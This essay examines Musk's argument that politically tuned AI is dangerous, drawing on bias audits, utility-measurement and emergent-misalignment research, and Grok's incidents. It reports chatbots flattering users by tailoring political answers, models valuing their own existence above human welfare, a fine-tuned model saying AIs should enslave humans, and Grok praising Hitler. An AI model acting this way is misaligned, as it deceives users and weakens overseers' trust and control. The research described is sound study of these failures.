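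The usual explanation is that a model represents a trait as a direction in a space of numbers. If training teaches it the direction *v* for "honest and kind", it also learns the opposite direction, −*v*, and a small disturbance might flip the sign. Another explanation is that many stories have kind characters who turn out to be villains. A model that continues a conversation could slip from kind to cruel more easily than back, because a villain may pretend to be kind but a kind character wouldn't give a cruel reply.

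Alexander thought the Waluigi effect was famous mainly for its name. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard to be anti-Nazi, and in his experience it would praise one historical figure after another but refuse to praise Hitler. He had never seen it switch to the opposite behaviour. The examples people gave him were thought experiments, or prompts that asked for that behaviour in a roundabout way. He also argued that if the effect were real, a curious AI would have a Waluigi too, which would sterilise the Earth because it preferred boring moon dust to cities.

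Musk had offered an answer to that last point three days earlier, when he said that nobody can invert physics. This confuses the facts with what an AI does with them. An AI can lie about gravity even though nobody can reverse it, and it has to know the truth to lie well.

Later work on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general, makes Musk's argument more plausible than it was in 2023. It suggests that a helpful model can easily take on a bad character. But that work used bad examples to bring out the character, while Musk's argument assumes that good examples would do the same. The model may well have learned the character from ordinary text before any moral training, in which case leaving out that training would not help.

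### Whose values, then?

Musk's critics share some of his unease. Alexander finds it "creepy" to program one culture's morality into AI, and says that even people who like the values of San Francisco professionals in 2023 should not want to make them permanent. Some people who once thought slavery acceptable changed their minds when they noticed that it conflicted with their better principles. Once developers have learned to make AIs follow orders, he would like an AI that could reason about morality in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares write that "the problem that distresses Elon Musk is real". They say that companies protect their brands by tuning models to avoid offence, which makes the models evasive and perhaps biased. They accept that xAI can tune its models differently and that this would make a better chatbot, but they think it would do nothing to make a superintelligence safe.

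Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, has also given the plan a modest reading. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025) notes that he held the post independently, for a salary of one dollar and no equity. In The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, the host suggested that a powerful system that maximises any one thing is probably a bad idea. Hendrycks stressed that he was not speaking for Musk or xAI, and said that Musk was focusing on a risk to society. He argued that the public will have to take part in momentous decisions about AI and needs to be well informed, so a more truthful chatbot and objective news summaries count as safety work.

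Hendrycks thought that "maybe some version" of an AI with truth as its specific objective would be safe, but he asked which theory of truth it would use. On a pragmatic theory, a belief is true if it works in practice, and an AI with that goal might behave differently from one that tried to match the facts. He noted that Musk had also mentioned civilisational happiness and human autonomy as goals. For chatbots and agents, Hendrycks favoured a duty of reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, meaning the sort of harm that ends in court rather than minor offence. This moral rule, borrowed from the law, answers "whose morality?" better than a claim to have no morality. A mixture of goals also avoids the problem with the even split, where the machine had only one goal. But if an AI spares people because it has a duty not to harm them, its restraint no longer depends on finding them interesting.

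Musk has been adding other values to truth. He told the investor Nikhil Kamath, in an interview covered by Newsio's *Elon Musk lists his three most important ingredients for AI* (2025), that "truth and beauty and curiosity" were the three most important things for AI. In an undated remark on Quotewise's *There are three things that I think are important*, he says that truth will keep an AI from going insane, curiosity will foster humanity, and a sense of beauty will make for a great future. People disagree about beauty at least as much as about morality, and no experiment can settle those disagreements.

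In the 2026 interview, Patel objected that Soviet and Nazi scientists had sought the truth in physics without becoming people anyone would want in power. Musk answered that scientists stuck in such a system don't necessarily believe in it, citing the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Germany still fired von Braun's rockets at London. Musk then acknowledged that his plan offered "only probabilities" and that Grok might not keep to its mission. He also said he would tell Grok, referring to humanity, "that's your daddy. Don't forget to expand human consciousness." This instruction to be loyal to people is probably a good one, but in 2023 Musk had expected curiosity to make it unnecessary.

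Huxiu reports that by October 2026 Musk also worried that a superintelligence trained on many stories of AI destroying humanity might absorb their hostility. The training data presumably includes his own speeches since 2014. He thought technologists should supply more hopeful stories.

That August he had told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, Landymore (2026) asks why it would matter who built it first if nobody could control it. It would matter if the first superintelligence kept the values its makers gave it. Musk would then have to get those values right on the first attempt, using training methods that he says sometimes mark correct answers wrong.

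## What do tests of chatbots and Grok's own record show?

Musk's argument starts with existing chatbots, which he says lean left and are dishonest as a result. He fears that this fault will spread to how they value human life. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, and xAI has spent three years trying to build a chatbot without the fault.

### Do chatbots lean left?

Most chatbots lean left when tested. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three sets of political questions to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. The largest set had 1,540 questions that the Pew Research Center had already put to Americans, so they could check whether a model answered more like Democrats or like Republicans. All six models were closer to the Democrats on most questions, including 75 to 82 percent of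 the 293 that divided the parties most. Every model also came out on the left in the other two sets.

Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models 500 of the most divisive Pew questions again, changing only how the person asking introduced themselves.

| Introduction | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

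A few words from the user moved every model to the right of centre. The shift to the left was much smaller, partly because models that start at 75 percent have little room to move further left. It may also have been smaller because some of the measured lean probably comes from models tailoring their answers to the researchers. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75 percent of the time even without an introduction, and they usually guessed that the person was a researcher or pollster. However, a model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence.

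*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found something similar in 7,500 longer conversations with six assistants. A scripted user chatted about a topic, mentioned a political opinion in passing, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the answers. On abortion, 0 meant it should always be illegal and 10 meant it should always be legal. Both judges were also being tested, but the main results were the same with either judge alone. The averages below cover only the answers that took a position.

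| Assistant | Answers that took no position | Lowest average for any group of users | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 | 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 | 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 | 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 | 4.05 |

Google's Gemma never took a position. Claude took one in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. DeepSeek told some users that abortion should almost always be legal and others that it should never be legal, but it would look moderate on a test that counted its refusals as neutral.

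The companies' own tests measure how fairly a model treats people rather than the opinions it expresses. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health policy, to check whether models put equal effort into both. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 and 94 for Anthropic's two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. A Claude model graded the responses, though other graders gave broadly similar results. Claude and Grok ran with their system prompts but GPT-5 ran without one, which Anthropic acknowledges can make an appreciable difference.

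OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 was about 30 percent less biased than the company's earlier models on some 500 questions, again with an OpenAI model as the grader. Angrily worded liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show any political bias, a figure that is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about something other than politics.

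The lean also appears outside American questionnaires. When researchers at the University of Copenhagen (2026) gave chatbots a quiz that Danish voters use to find a candidate, the chatbots came out in the centre or left of centre. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly see a left-wing slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral.

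So Musk is right that the tested chatbots lean left. But he fears values that would persist in a superintelligence, and the leanings measured in these tests change when the user mentions being a Republican. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also places larger tuned models on the libertarian left, but cautions against reading this as proof that every model has a stable preference.

### Does a left lean mean lying?

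If political correctness is untruth, as Musk told Carlson, then training a model on the truth should make it less politically correct. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports a directly relevant experiment on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during tuning so that it learns to give answers that score well.

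The researchers trained reward models of three sizes to score true statements higher than false ones, using four collections of everyday facts, school science, facts from Wikipedia, and questions designed to elicit false answers. The collections contained very little political content, and the researchers removed what they found. They then had the twelve resulting models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair containing one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. Eleven of the twelve models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the larger models usually leaned further left.

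This is awkward for Musk, but it doesn't show that left-wing views are correct. The models preferred left-leaning statements about labour unions and right-leaning ones about taxes and the death penalty. Science facts can't settle whether to execute murderers, so the models must have picked up something besides truth. Fulay and colleagues checked whether wording was the cause, for instance whether false statements and conservative ones both contained "not" more often. Wording might explain the result for the everyday facts but not for the other three collections, and they leave the cause open. The models were also small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so a much larger chatbot might behave differently.

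They cite earlier research which found that untuned models tended to lean further right and moved left when developers tuned them. That supports Musk's complaint about tuning, but it fits badly with what he told Rogan about a "woke" internet.

Flattery is better evidence of dishonesty. If a model gives a Democrat one opinion and a Republican the opposite, its answers are tailored to please them and can't both be sincere. Timoneda attributes this to tuning, because the people who rate a model's answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. Musk has therefore found a real problem with honesty, but the training that causes it also rewards agreement with conservatives.

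### Do models value some lives above others?

Musk's most alarming examples concern an AI that gives more weight to something like correct pronouns than to a human life. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such weights in real models. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, was one of the researchers.

They wrote 500 short descriptions of events, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put each pair in both orders, so that a model which always picked "A" would come out as indifferent. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, with an average *μ* and a variance *σ²*. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

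P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the size of the difference into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

Utilities also imply exchange rates. If saving ten people from one group has the same utility as saving one person from another, the model treats each member of the second group as worth ten of the first, even if its answer to a direct question would contradict this.

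The models' choices were surprisingly consistent. Someone choosing at random would make circular choices, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, in a quarter of all sets of three options. The largest models did so in less than 1 percent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that some models placed their own existence above human well-being, despite tuning meant to prevent this.

Musk can fairly cite this as evidence that a model may have priorities its makers did not intend. But valuing its own existence above people's welfare has no obvious connection with diversity, and would be at least as dangerous in a "based" AI. The method is also a problem, because the instructions force a model to rank two human lives when it would normally refuse. The test therefore measures what the model does when it must pick a letter, and the model may act differently when it has a real task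 and can decline.

### Does bad training spread?

Musk's argument about lying assumes that training an AI to be dishonest in a small way can make it malicious in general. Researchers have found something close to this, called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on thousands of examples of code with security holes that the user had not asked for and did not know about. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the examples contained the same kind of code but the user had requested it for a computer security class.

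That comparison suggests that the deception caused the damage, which is close to what Musk believes. By the same reasoning, training a model to secretly alter people's pictures might be riskier than training it to be polite. Someone could test this by training one copy of a model to add diversity secretly and another to add it on request, then asking both the same unrelated questions. An experiment with insecure code can't replace this test, because training on sabotage may affect a model very differently from training on a clumsy attempt at inclusion.

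*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread as broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the bad training partly predicted how well it would behave on that question afterward. The effect therefore depends on the original model as well as the bad examples.

### Grok's record

Soon after Grok's release in late 2023, the researcher David Rozado gave it the Political Compass, a questionnaire that sorts people by their economic and social opinions. Grok scored on the left, slightly further left than ChatGPT. Musk promised "immediate action" to make it more neutral, but in early 2024 it still answered the question about Caitlyn Jenner much as Gemini did.

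In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added the instruction on their own initiative and that nobody had caught it in review.

For a few hours in May, Grok answered unrelated questions on Musk's social network, X, by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the murder of white farmers. A month earlier, its answers had contradicted Musk on this, stating that no trustworthy source supported the claim. In May, Grok replied to users that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real, and that this conflicted with its purpose of giving answers based on evidence. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts.

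In May Grok was in roughly the position that Musk thinks led HAL to kill. It changed the subject to South Africa and told people about the order it had been given. The failure was embarrassing but not violent, and the order didn't come from anyone promoting diversity.

In June 2025, after a user complained that Grok was too progressive, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. In the new system prompt, xAI told Grok to assume that opinions from the media were biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" (after a video game villain) and said that a Holocaust-like response to hatred of white people would be "effective".

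Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July xAI said that a change to code outside the language model had restored some old instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to be "maximally based", not to worry about offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the people it was replying to. As a result, xAI said, Grok had copied the extremists among them. xAI deleted that code. It also removed the line about politically incorrect claims, but put it back on 15 July.

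If xAI's account is right, this was not emergent misalignment, because nobody had retrained the model. It was still the worst thing any well-known chatbot had said about killing people, and it came while xAI was trying to make Grok less "woke". The instruction about political incorrectness probably wasn't enough to cause it alone, since xAI restored it a week later. The instruction to copy users' tone would have been dangerous on a network with many extremists, whatever the company's politics. But a developer worried about how political instructions affect an AI should have been more careful with these.

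Grok 4, released on 9 July, had a different fault. When people asked for its opinion on subjects such as abortion or Israel, it often searched for Musk's posts first. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinions, and so looked for the company's opinions. xAI instructed it to rely on its own analysis instead. In November 2025, Grok nevertheless described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and funnier than Jerry Seinfeld. Musk attributed these answers to "adversarial prompting".

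xAI has now blamed an employee, an intruder in the system prompt, leftover code and its users. All four explanations may be true. Together they show how little it takes, sometimes one sentence, to change what a supposedly truth-seeking AI tells millions of people.

Grok has also caused harm unrelated to left-right politics. From December 2025, users had it alter photographs of women, and some of children, to show them in underwear. Court filings in June 2026 revealed that the Pentagon had used a government version of Grok in its Maven system during military operations against Iran. The people running those operations chose to use Grok, so this isn't the danger Musk describes, though it shows that an AI can play a part in killing without being "woke".

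### Has Grok become neutral, or accurate?

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots given political quizzes, only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington changed. In September 2025 The New York Times compared thousands of answers from different versions of Grok. Before the July changes, Grok had said it could not tell without more data whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but afterwards it said the left had been.

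Grok's measured political leaning depends on the test. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses extended role-play, seven of eight models leaned left and Grok leaned slightly right, though its lean was too small to rule out chance. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes the evidence on Grok as mixed, since some evaluations place it on the left with the other models.

Grok scored 96 percent for even-handedness in Anthropic's test but appeared less even-handed in Timoneda's results on abortion. The two tests measured different things. Anthropic mostly asked for help with each side's case, and Grok helped both sides. Timoneda asked for Grok's own views. Grok 4.3 rarely took a position, but when it did, it agreed with conservatives and gave liberals answers around the middle of the scale or somewhat to the right. It was also the only assistant that argued with strongly liberal users before they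 had asked it anything. Grok 3 had accommodated both sides, but Grok 4.3 stopped doing so for liberals while continuing to do so for conservatives.

Some of Timoneda's other results are worse for Grok as a truth-seeking AI. Grok deferred to climate sceptics more than any other assistant did, even though climate change is a topic with an established answer. It also adjusted its opinion the most to match users' views on pineapple on pizza, which Timoneda included because the topic has no stakes. Grok's opinion of pineapple rose by 4.34 points out of ten with each step in the user's view, from dislike to no strong view to liking.

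Grok's record on news is also poor. In September 2025 it named an innocent Canadian as the killer of the activist Charlie Kirk, repeating a claim from a fake account. The following month the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reported that Grok often amplified pro-Kremlin narratives by citing posts from Russian state journalists. ChatGPT also relied on many Russian state sources.

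In October 2025 Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, because he considered Wikipedia "woke". Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, but only about half of Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as though a more conservative author had written it. Grokipedia moved the most conservative politicians further right and the most liberal ones further left, so its readers see a more polarised country than Wikipedia's do. Koch and Posztos did not find simple favouritism, and Republicans whose races had attracted money from Musk's political action committee got no extra help. The comparison measured how the biographies read, so it does not show which encyclopedia is more accurate.
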